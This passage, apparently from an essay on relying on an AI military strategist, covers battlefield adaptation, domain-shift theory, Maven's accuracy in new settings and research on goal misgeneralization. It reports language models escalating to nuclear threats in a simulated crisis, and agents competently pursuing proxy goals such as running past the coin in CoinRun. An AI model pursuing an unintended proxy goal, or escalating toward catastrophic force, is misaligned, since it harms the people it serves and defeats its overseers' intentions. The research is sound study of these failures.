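An army can also turn an enemy's successful method against him. A veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk, writing in War on the Rocks, recalls that Russian troops were listening to his unit's radio in January 2025. He faked a call for help from a trench that his side might already have lost. Two minutes later, a drone camera showed Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check. Interception had worked well enough for the Russians to trust it, and by acting on the false call they revealed their position.

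Russia uses a similar tactic against Ukraine's air defences. According to media reports cited in the same essay, about half the drones in Russian swarms are unarmed decoys. Each decoy costs less than $10,000 but looks like an armed drone on radar. A Western missile that shoots it down can cost several hundred thousand dollars or more, so a defender could destroy every target and still be losing. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500.

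A decoy may fool target-recognition software only until the software's owners retrain it on confirmed examples. The essay's author expects that period to be short but admits that outsiders cannot observe it. He runs a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in the idea.

In September 2026 Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in an operation that combined jamming, strikes on drone pilots and false signals about where it would attack. The corps's deputy commander said afterward that his troops had disrupted or suppressed around 20,000 Russian drones. This is the winning side's own figure, and calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many drones got through. Still, the operation suggests that a drone force that has made movement in the open dangerous can temporarily lose control of a sector.

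Ruzic argues that Russia adapts quickly because sanctions and shortages force it to accept risks that richer militaries avoid. Some of his evidence comes from Russian claims, and he concedes that scarcity can also make a force worse. His time measurements are more useful here than his explanation. An AI strategist trained on a year of this war would have learned mostly from weapons and tactics that one side or the other had since changed.

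### From Venezuela to Iran, 2026

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with relatively little bloodshed. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says the operation inflated President Trump's expectations of what could happen in Iran. *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, by Ewers and Tabatabai, suggests two other possible precedents. One is the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, in which the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The other is the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani during Trump's first term, which brought only a muted response. If they and RUSI are right, the administration was relying on three past successes, two of them against Iran itself.

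The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. Their opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and an estimated 40 officials. Feldstein (2026) reports in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by the ceasefire. He argues that the Americans could not have kept up this pace without the Maven system.

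Iran could not win an air war, so it attacked what its enemies and their partners most needed. On the first day it launched missiles or drones at all six Gulf Arab states, including Oman, which American analysts had expected it to spare. It later hit more than 80 energy sites in the region and severely damaged a third of them. The attacks knocked out 17 percent of Qatar's liquefied natural gas exports. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the Gulf's oil, with mines, drones, small boats and anti-ship missiles. It let through its own cargo and that of selected states, and charged some ships a toll. Oil rose above $100 a barrel.

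#### What Iran had learned

Before the 2026 war, Iran fought shorter rounds with Israel in 2024 and with Israel and the United States in June 2025. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran used these rounds to study how missile defences responded. In them it fired in measured waves, often without much precision. In 2026 it picked its targets more carefully, favouring energy sites, ports and supply hubs, where each hit would do the most economic and political damage. On this account, the change took nearly two years, with about eight months between the last round and the new war.

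Chatham House treats Iran's earlier restraint as deliberate strategy. That is easier to conclude in hindsight, since a government that was merely weak or frightened might have acted the same way. Much of what Iran used in 2026 also predated its contest with Israel. Feldstein traces its drones and missiles to the war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iran could not get spare parts for its American aircraft. Iran already had those weapons when the 2026 war began, and seems to have learned mainly which targets to hit.

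Adaptation explains only part of the difference between Iran and Venezuela. Ewers and Tabatabai point out that the Islamic Republic had spent decades building military, clerical and civilian institutions that could keep power without any one leader. When Khamenei died, Mojtaba Khamenei replaced him. Iran had those institutions before the Maduro operation, so anyone who expected a similar result had misjudged what Iran was already like.

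The war did far more damage to Iran than to the United States. Feldstein reports at least 1,700 Iranian dead and damage worth $270 billion, or 57 percent of the country's annual output. The United States had spent more than $25 billion and used about half its stock of extended-range stealth cruise missiles. But on 21 July, nearly five months after the first strikes, Chatham House judged that the United States had not achieved its main aims. Iran's government had survived, still insisted on enriching uranium, and now also refused to give up control of Hormuz.

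#### What part AI played

Because AI helped to choose the targets, some writers have also blamed it for the strategy. Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, makes the strongest version of this argument in *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement*. He writes that AI planning tools gave low probabilities to the closing of Hormuz and to direct attacks on Gulf states because their data came from years in which Iran had relied on allied militias instead. He says the tools also generated scenarios in which Iran escalated further, but marked them as low-confidence and left them in annexes.

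An AI strategist could easily fail in this way, and the ministers in the hypothetical state should worry about it. But Srivatsan produces no planning document and quotes nobody who used the tools. For these passages he cites news reports and commentary on the Gulf, Red Cross web pages, and articles on military AI, including one from 2024 on Israel's targeting in Gaza and another from December 2025, before the war began.

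Marcus reaches a similar view in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. He had overheard a diplomat from a country outside the conflict say that the United States "presumably" used AI in its strategy. Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, argues that it would have done badly because generative AI copes poorly with situations unlike its training data and tends to flatter its users. He labels the post a hot take and gives no evidence that anyone used AI to decide on the war.

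There is better evidence for a human explanation. RUSI reports that the CIA warned, weeks before the attack, that hardliners could replace Khamenei. American intelligence officials thought Israel's plans to topple Iran's government were out of touch with reality, and leaked reports consistently found the government in no danger. The United States had also planned for decades for Hormuz to be closed. If American press reports are accurate, political leaders played down the warnings because they expected overwhelming force to succeed. That optimism may have come partly from Israel's intelligence service, Mossad. According to Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?*, Mossad reportedly promised it could set off a quick uprising, and Prime Minister Netanyahu passed this on to Trump.

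That evidence has weaknesses. RUSI's account depends partly on leaks, and officials who leak after a disappointing war have a reason to show that they were right. Just Security notes that Washington and Jerusalem seemed repeatedly surprised and asks whether their spies had failed to learn Iran's plans. Ewers and Tabatabai say that experts correctly predicted that Iran's government would survive but overestimated how much its allied militias would do. These accounts differ on whether analysts failed to predict what happened or leaders ignored them, but all of them can explain the result without an AI system.

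AI may have contributed indirectly. A military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day may find it easier to believe in a short war, though nobody has shown that this influenced the decision. Finding out would take planning records that show what probabilities the tools gave and who saw them. For now, the Iran war is good evidence that success against one enemy, or in an earlier round of fighting against the same one, may not carry over, but not that an AI strategist caused the failure.

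### Whose cycle is shorter

Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the American effort against the U-boats, wrote in 1945 that the side that countered quickly, before its opponent had perfected a new method, had a decided advantage. For example, suppose a state introduces a new method every 20 weeks and its enemy needs eight weeks to counter each one. The state then has the advantage 40 percent of the time. If an AI strategist cuts the 20 weeks to ten, the state has the advantage 80 percent of the time. If the enemy also gets an AI system and cuts its eight weeks to four, the figure returns to 40 percent.

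An AI strategist would probably help most with changes in tactics, because a commander can order them at once. Dönitz changed his U-boats' tactics by radio while they were at sea, but new receivers took months to design and fit. A strategist could also notice a countermeasure sooner. In the summer of 1942, British crews flying 4,000 hours in a month could expect about 36 U-boat sightings. If the enemy had halved that rate, one month of flying would have revealed the change, because a drop to 18 would have been too large to put down to chance.

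However quickly the strategist calculates, it would still have to wait for that month of flying and then explain the drop correctly. The Germans had the new British radar in their possession for months and still blamed infrared detectors and their own receivers. An AI system might have done better, but an enemy can also feed it false clues, and the faster it learns from them, the sooner it will make the wrong change.

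Faster learning also wouldn't help if leaders ignored the results. According to RUSI, the United States already had a good enough forecast of what would follow Khamenei's death, but its leaders did not act on it.

The physicist Herbert York called the belief that some innovation will bring a permanent advantage "the fallacy of the last move". McCue describes the opposite mistake of rejecting every innovation because the enemy will eventually counter it. British patrols in the Bay of Biscay used about 78,000 hours of labour for each U-boat they sank, and Germany needed at least 250,000 to build one. So temporary advantages were well worth having, even though each lasted only a few months. A state can reasonably use a strategist whose methods will eventually fail, as long as it keeps checking whether they still work.

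Correcting a failing approach is much easier for patrols than for wars. An air force gets patrol results every day and can drop a failing tactic within weeks. A strategist that chooses campaigns and war aims may wait years between results, and some enemy responses, such as closing a strait, do most of their damage the first time.

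## New theatres and new technologies

A strategist can begin to fail even if no enemy has studied it, because the theatre or the technology can change for unrelated reasons. The hypothetical state's fifth enemy happens to be across a strait. Drones become cheaper because their makers cut prices to sell more of them.

### How conditions can change

A new war may present familiar situations in different proportions. Suppose that four-fifths of the attacks in the old wars crossed open fields and one-fifth went into towns, and that the next war reverses these proportions. Before each attack, the strategist predicts whether it will break through. It gets 2 percent of these predictions wrong in fields and 17 percent wrong in towns, so its overall error was 5 percent in the old wars and will be 14 percent in the new one. The error rises even though the strategist has seen both kinds of attack before,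 because most attacks are now of the kind it predicts less accurately. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

New technology may also change the right answer to a familiar situation. A supply column that drove by day along a road 20 kilometres behind the front was fairly safe when the enemy had few aircraft. Once the enemy has thousands of cheap drones, the column should drive at night or stay off the road. Unless someone has added drones to the strategist's inputs, the situation looks the same to it as before, and it has no sign that the old answer is wrong.

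The strategist may face a situation it has never seen, such as a landing on a defended beach when all its training wars were on land. A learned policy outputs some action for any input, so the strategist would still produce a landing plan, in the same format and at the same speed as its plans for land battles.

The general staff can adjust for new proportions before the war starts by sorting the old results by type of ground and recalculating, as in the example of the fields and towns. When the right answer itself has changed, the staff needs results from the new conditions, and it has none for the landing.

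### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a rule can do when it moves to a new setting. Their theorem covers rules that answer yes or no, such as the prediction that an attack will break through. A setting consists of a distribution of situations and the right answer to each. The theorem is:

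error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

Here d measures the distance between the settings. Any two rules that the system could have learned disagree at some rate in the old setting and at some rate in the new one. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules produces. λ is the lowest total error, adding the old setting's to the new one's, that any single rule can achieve.

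The proof compares the strategist with that best joint rule. In the new setting, the strategist can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or where the two disagree. The share of situations on which they disagree is at most ½d higher in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share there is at most the sum of their error rates in that setting. Adding these bounds gives the theorem.

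In the example of the fields and towns, the old error is 5 percent. Two rules that agree about every field and disagree about every town would disagree on 20 percent of the old attacks and 80 percent of the new ones, so half the distance is 60 points. If some rule is right everywhere, λ is zero. The ceiling is the sum of these three terms, 65 percent, but the strategist's real error in the new country is 14 percent. The ceiling is not a forecast, since it can be several times the real error.

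Drones that reverse right answers raise λ instead. Suppose the next war brings the same situations as before, equally often, but drones have reversed the right answer in 40 percent of them. The distance is zero, but any rule that was right about a reversed case is now wrong about it. Even the best joint rule therefore has errors in the two wars that add up to 40 points, and the ceiling is 45 percent. The strategist's real error would be between 35 and 45 percent, depending on how many of its old mistakes were in reversed cases, so this time the ceiling is close to it.

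If the system could have learned two rules that agree about every land attack and disagree about every beach landing, half the distance is 100 points and the theorem's ceiling on error is useless. The distance would be smaller if every rule the system could learn obeyed the same general principles, for example about how much fuel a tank needs per kilometre. People who expect a strategist's skill to carry over from land attacks to landings are in effect assuming this. Nobody can list the rules a large neural network could have learned to check whether the assumption holds.

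#### What a staff can measure before the war

Ben-David and colleagues showed that the distance between the old and new settings can be estimated from descriptions of situations, without knowing how any of them turned out. In the simplest version, the staff trains a second program to tell old situations from new ones. If it mistakes 30 percent of the old for new and 20 percent of the new for old, half the distance is one minus the sum of those error rates, or 0.5. If the program does no better than guessing, the settings are close.

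The estimate needs a large allowance for chance. With m situations from each setting, the allowance is 4√((2v ln 2m + ln(2/δ))/m), where v measures how varied the learnable rules are and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. It comes to about 20 points for very simple rules (v = 10), 100,000 situations from each setting and a 5 percent risk, and would be far larger for a modern neural network. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that such distances are hard to compute, because they require a search for the most extreme case, and that the theory is practical only where each situation has one fixed answer. War does not meet this condition, because the same attack can succeed one day and fail the next.

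*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring λ, which reflects how much the right answers differ between settings, usually requires some results from the new setting. So before the war the staff can estimate how unfamiliar the new theatre looks, but not how many of the old right answers have become wrong there. Ben-David and colleagues expected the right answers to differ little between settings, which was reasonable for their examples, since people mostly agree about which emails are spam. But a new weapon can change many answers at once.

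### Snow, jungle and tanks without turrets

Maven's image-recognition software has been moved to new settings several times. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that its developers first trained it on drone footage from the Middle East, Somalia and Afghanistan because American drones were flying there. Once the algorithms worked tolerably in desert, the team tried them in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. Accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70 percent.

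In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were useless for judging whether a strike had worked. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) relays a Bloomberg report that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven and 30 percent for Maven in snow.

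The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. None of the accounts defines "accuracy", which could mean the share of real tanks that the software found or the share of its finds that were real, and the figures may come from tests of different difficulty. The accounts are also probably not independent, because Manson works for Bloomberg.

*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the software's scores began to rise again after American officers gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had Microsoft and Amazon retrain the algorithms overnight. Manson told The Wire China that the recovery took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war. Since 2023 the Pentagon has collected images of Chinese ships to prepare for the next theatre. The algorithms can now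 sometimes pick out a Chinese destroyer, but even spray on a boat's only camera can make them lose track of a target.

Retraining worked in Ukraine because correct labels were easy to get. Anyone who knows tanks can label a picture of one, and a single column of tanks supplies many pictures. An AI strategist that had to relearn which wars are worth fighting would get only one example per war.

### When the better strategist becomes the worse one

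One recent experiment suggests that a state can't rely on past records to choose between AI strategists for new conditions, because the change may hurt some systems more than others. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of language models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games.

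Each turn, the models assessed the crisis, predicted the other side's next move, announced an intended action and then chose their actual one. Their options ran from surrender through conventional attacks to strategic nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time. The side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a lead of five points on the territory scale ended the game. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the players knew from the scenario when the crisis would end.

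| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | With a deadline | All games against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) | 4–8 |

Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. Across all opponents, it won all six of its games without a deadline, which puts the upper bound on its loss rate at 39 percent by the method used for the ministers' record. That bound holds only for more games of the same kind, and Claude lost 67 percent of its games with deadlines.

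Payne attributes the reversal mainly to a change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. Without a deadline, it seldom went beyond nuclear threats, and its opponents learned that they could safely push it back. When a deadline meant that restraint would end in certain defeat, it escalated sharply. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 on Payne's scale (nuclear posturing) to 900 (between a threat of strategic nuclear attack and a final warning). Claude's median was about 850 with or without a deadline.

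Claude lost more often without behaving very differently, because its opponent had changed. In one 12-turn game, it led by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint was evidence of how it behaved when it had time, but Claude used it to predict what GPT-5.2 would do with almost no time left.

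Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward careful and inoffensive answers, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not a ban on it. He says nobody outside the company can confirm this.

The evidence is thin. If Claude's eight wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against the other models, a split at least as lopsided as 6–0 and 2–4 would occur about 6 percent of the time. The same is true of GPT-5.2, though the two results are not independent, since some of Claude's losses are GPT-5.2's wins. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so the subject of the crisis may also have affected the results. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the models' behaviour was consistent enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines were the cause. Luck also played a part in two games against Gemini, when a rule that simulates accidents turned a lesser nuclear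 move by GPT-5.2 into full strategic war. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Winning this simulation is also a poor measure of good strategy. Most games ended with one side far ahead on territory after at least one side had used nuclear weapons, an outcome no sane government would count as a success.

Even so, the experiment gives an example of a ranking that depends on a condition few people would think to test. A staff preparing for a new war would consider the terrain, the climate and the enemy's weapons, but might not consider whether the crisis has a fixed end date. If it judged each model on all 12 of its games, it would prefer Claude's 8–4 record to GPT-5.2's 6–6 and choose the weaker model for a crisis with a deadline.

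### Germany's plan for 1941

Human planners have made the same kind of error on a far larger scale. Germany beat Poland in about five weeks in 1939 and France in about six in 1940, each time by driving armoured forces deep behind enemy lines and cutting off the defending armies. Hitler planned another quick campaign in Directive No. 21, his December 1940 order for the invasion of the Soviet Union. Armoured spearheads were to destroy most of the Red Army in western Russia before it could retreat into the interior.

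Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. On 3 July Franz Halder, chief of the German army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the campaign had probably been won within two weeks. On 11 August he wrote that the staff had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

The old method still won battles. German forces surrounded Soviet armies near Kiev in September and near Vyazma in October, and took hundreds of thousands of prisoners each time. The French government had asked for an armistice after losing its best armies, but the Soviet government raised new ones. The situation was familiar, but the right response had changed because encircling the enemy's main force no longer ended the war.

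Long supply routes, a minor difficulty for the German army in the west, became a constant one in the Soviet Union. The Channel coast is less than 400 kilometres from Germany's western border, but Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from the German starting line. Soviet railways used a wider track than German ones, so engineers had to convert the lines before German trains could use them, and until then the armies depended on trucks and horses. German supply planners knew that trucks could not sustain an advance much beyond 500 kilometres without a pause, but the army command expected to win before that point. In October rain turned the unpaved roads to mud, and in December a Soviet counter-offensive drove the Germans back from Moscow.

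Earlier victories were only one reason for German confidence. Nazi leaders also despised the Soviet population on racial grounds, and the Red Army had done badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, after Stalin had purged many of its officers. So the case doesn't isolate the effect of past success, but it does show planners treating a quick collapse as the normal result of a successful encirclement and fitting their supply plans to it.

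### Systems that learn new games quickly

AI systems have become much better at handling unfamiliar problems, which is a serious objection to judging them by how older systems performed in snow. ARC-AGI-3 is a test that consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things, and people can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score rose from about 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard set-up. An AI that can discover the rules of an unknown game might also work out how to cross a strait.

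This is good evidence that the newest systems can adapt, but it doesn't come from a record of victories. If the ministers accept it, they should prefer a new model that does better on unfamiliar problems to the strategist that won all four wars, even if the new model has never fought one. They can't combine the new model's score with the old model's wins, because no single system has both.

A game also lets the player experiment at little risk, because a wrong move loses only a turn and the player sees the result at once. In an amphibious landing, the first experiment may lose a division, and the staff may not learn for weeks why it failed. Drones are easier to experiment with, since the strategist could learn a lot about them from minor clashes.

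The result also depends heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 62.7 percent, scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different set-up, which used features that OpenAI, its developer, designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. A military headquarters would use a third set-up, and nobody knows how well the model would do there.

### The margin over human commanders

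Human commanders also do badly in new conditions, as Halder's staff did. A state that dropped its AI strategist because it expected the strategist to do worse would still need somebody to plan the war, and the human staff's performance might decline even more. So only the strategist's advantage over the people who would replace it has to carry over to the new theatre.

Suppose the strategist would win 90 percent of its wars on the plains and the human staff would win 70 percent. If the strategist would win 60 percent across the strait and the staff 45 percent, the strategist's win rate has fallen 30 points but it is still the better choice. If the strategist would win 40 percent there and the staff 55 percent, it is the worse choice. Neither the four victories nor a test of the strategist alone would be enough to tell which case holds.

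The image-recognition figures have this gap. York's article gives the soldiers' general success rate but not their rate in snow, so the margin between soldiers and software in snow is unknown. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team had no human baseline for a long time. Some members thought the comparison unfair anyway, because the software scans areas too large for any number of analysts to cover, and people then check what it finds. An AI strategist might likewise be worth keeping for the number of options it can examine, even in a theatre where its first choice is often wrong.

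Human planners have some advantages over an AI strategist in unfamiliar conditions. Staff officers working separately will usually make different mistakes, and their disagreement can warn a commander that the problem is hard, whereas copies of one strategist are likely to make the same mistake. But if the general staff has let the strategist do the planning for seven years, its officers have had little practice, and the strategist may outperform them only because their skills have declined.

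### Holding back a theatre

A state can get some evidence of how an AI strategist would perform in a new theatre by testing it on a known theatre left out of its training. Suppose developers have simulated campaigns from plains, mountains, deserts, cities and islands. They can train one copy of the system on the first four theatres and test it on islands, then train another on all but cities and test it on cities, and so on for each theatre.

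Suppose the copies win 85 percent of campaigns in theatres they trained on. In theatres that the developers held back from training, they win 82 percent on plains, 78 in deserts, 70 in mountains, 61 in cities and 44 on islands. The average is 67 percent, 18 points lower than in the familiar theatres. For a cabinet about to send forces across a strait, the island figure is more relevant than the average. If a human staff plans the same campaigns, the test also shows how much better or worse the copies do than the staff in each theatre.

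The US military could run a similar test on Thunderforge, its AI planning project. Drinkall (2025) reports in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that the Pentagon intends to extend the project from the first two regional commands to all of them. Each extension will take the planner into a new theatre, where staff could test it on their own past campaigns before relying on it.

Drinkall's experiment tested three commercial language models in 90 simulated crises set in three regions, partly to see how much the results depended on the region. He measured harm to civilians rather than victory, because strategic decisions rarely have one correct answer to score a model against. The average civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 on his scale in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test in a new theatre therefore has to run for as long as the campaign might, or it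 will miss such changes.

Held-back tests on five theatres provide only five cases, however many campaigns the developers simulate in each, so passing all five would still be compatible with failing in 45 percent of theatres of that general sort. The tests also evaluate the training method rather than the strategist used in war, because the state would normally train that strategist on all five theatres.

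It can be hard to test a commercial language model on conditions that were absent from its training. A model trained on histories of the Pacific war has learned something about island warfare, even if the developers remove every island campaign from its military training. Developers can also spoil a test by using it too often. If they try 20 versions of a model and keep the one that does best on islands, they have in effect trained it on islands.

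To see how the strategist handles new technologies, the developers could train a copy only on wars up to 2021 and test it on the fighting in Ukraine, where cheap drones changed what an army could safely do by day. This test comes closest to the fifth war, in which the strategist will face weapons that barely appear in its training data. But its designers already know to put drones in the simulator, and they could not do the same for a weapon that nobody has used yet.

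## Losing skill, or keeping it for the wrong goal

A test on a held-back theatre measures whether the strategist's campaigns still succeed there, but they may succeed at something the state did not want. Researchers call it capability misgeneralization when a system acts incompetently in new conditions, and goal misgeneralization when it acts competently there but toward a goal nobody intended. Two papers from 2022 define goal misgeneralization in ways that agree on clear cases but disagree on some that a cabinet might well face.

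### Two definitions

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal failure as a case in which such a system earns a low reward in new conditions because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward.

To decide whether a system is pursuing anything, they compare two explanations of its moves. It may be an agent, which chooses moves that lead to some goal, or a device, which follows a fixed rule from what it sees to what it does. For a sequence of moves τ, they calculate:

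p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

η is the probability that the researchers assign to each goal or rule beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R makes the moves τ. When a policy's reward is low, it shows goal failure if p_agt is on average larger than p_dev, and loss of skill if p_dev is larger.

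Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using policies they had scripted. One policy walked straight to the square where the goal used to be. Another had memorised a single route and wandered at random until it reached that route. The method gave the first policy a probability above 99.9 percent of being an agent, and the second about 7 percent. So the definition separates clear cases, but it needs a probability for every goal the system might have. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger worlds, so nobody could carry it out for a war.

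*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal failure for any system that learns. A system is capable of a task in some setting if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training it from scratch. The paper describes this account of capability as provisional. The system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if, with no further tuning, an observer can view it as doing that task well. A goal failure occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. These definitions don't require the system to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

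The definitions differ on a strategist that takes ground expertly but could not hold a coalition together whatever its developers told it to do. Langosco and colleagues would call this a goal failure, since the strategist pursues something and scores badly. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, since the strategist lacks the skill that the intended goal requires. Their definition is more useful to a cabinet because new instructions or brief retraining might correct a strategist that has the skill, but would do little for one that lacks it.

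*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define a low reward and that Shah and colleagues don't give a formal reference value for judging performance.

Neither definition covers a badly chosen reward. If the developers scored the strategist on square kilometres captured and it captures as many as it can, it is doing what they trained it to do. Langosco and colleagues separate the cases by score. A system with a badly chosen reward scores well on that reward, while a system with a goal failure scores poorly on the reward it trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also distinguishes the two. Its example of a badly chosen goal is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were right, but no better at being right. Let us suppose that the strategist's developers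 avoided this mistake and scored it on settlements, lives and allies.

### Two goals, one set of orders

A correct score can still teach the wrong goal, because it depends only on what the system does in the situations it meets. The four short wars ended before the state's two allies could tire of the fighting, so a policy that aimed to gain territory would have earned the same scores as one that aimed for a settlement with the allies still supporting the state. Territory was a proxy, meaning that gaining it went together with the intended goal in those wars but might not in others.

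Further independent wins of this kind would lower the upper bound on the strategist's loss rate, but the cabinet would learn nothing from them about the strategist's goal, because both policies would have won them all. Ministers who began by thinking the two goals equally likely should still think so after four wins, or after 400. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals may be indistinguishable by behaviour during training yet lead to different behaviour outside it.

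Shah and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It rates each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, especially stops. Both times she booked in the past, she took the only non-stop flight, although it flew at night and a cheaper flight was available. The weights 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choices, but they describe a customer who likes expensive night flights. If several non-stop flights were available, a program that had learned those weights would favour the expensive ones at night.

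Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for goal failure. Training must be varied enough to give the system skills that survive a change of conditions, and some proxy must match the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Both conditions are common, but they don't guarantee the failure, since the system may learn the intended goal anyway. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to favour a proxy that is simpler to detect than the real goal or gives more frequent signals. Territory has both advantages, because a strategist can read it off the map every evening, whereas a settlement comes once a war and the map doesn't show an ally's patience.

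### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues also ran what they describe as the first experiments to demonstrate goal failure. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising a few of them does not help. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

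They then trained more agents, varying how often the coin had a random position in training. Moving it in just 2 percent of levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran on to the end. Moving it more often helped further. They separately counted games in which the agent died or got stuck, as capability failures. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, allowing for the times it would run into the coin by accident. The agent that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than that, so the coin still had some influence on its path.

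Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs for each condition. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level scored almost the same when the coin was invisible. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

For the hypothetical state, the equivalent of a moved coin is a simulated war in which taking ground does not bring peace. If 2 percent of the strategist's training wars had been like that, it might have learned the right goal, and adding them would have taken little effort. But the researchers who moved the coin knew which object to move. A developer has to guess which of the many things that occurred together in past wars will not do so in the next one, and Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty with the remedy.

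Agents in other games from the same study learned different proxies. In one game, the agent used keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already held. Similarly, a strategist trained in wars where shells were always scarce might keep raiding depots for them when it already has more than its guns can fire.

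In another game, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Its training had never shown whether colour or shape defined the goal, so the developers' intention could not have determined which one the agent followed.

A low score alone could still mean that an agent had lost skill. To check for this, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scored its agents on the proxy, which had played no part in their training. The agents that did badly at the true goal had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

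### Success that changes the conditions

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments, Monster Gridworld, shows how a system's own success can bring about the new conditions. An agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but if a monster runs into an agent holding one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while any monsters remain, then switch to apples.

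Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step test games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. They had already received the information they needed, because they had sometimes earned points for eating apples and never for collecting shields. Agents trained on 100-step games experienced the monster-free stage and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

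An AI strategist trained on five-week wars has the same gap. It has learned to defeat an enemy's main army, but its developers have never scored what it does in the eighth month after that defeat.

In the second experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed with every game. It gained points for a correct sphere and lost them for a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed the new partner and kept losing points, even though it could observe the points. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and the agent lost far fewer points.

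Another team had built this agent to study how AI systems learn from others, so the case shows that goal failure can arise without anyone intending it. Shah and colleagues warn, however, that they designed many of their other examples to produce the failure, so those examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

### Language models and agents in 2025 and 2026

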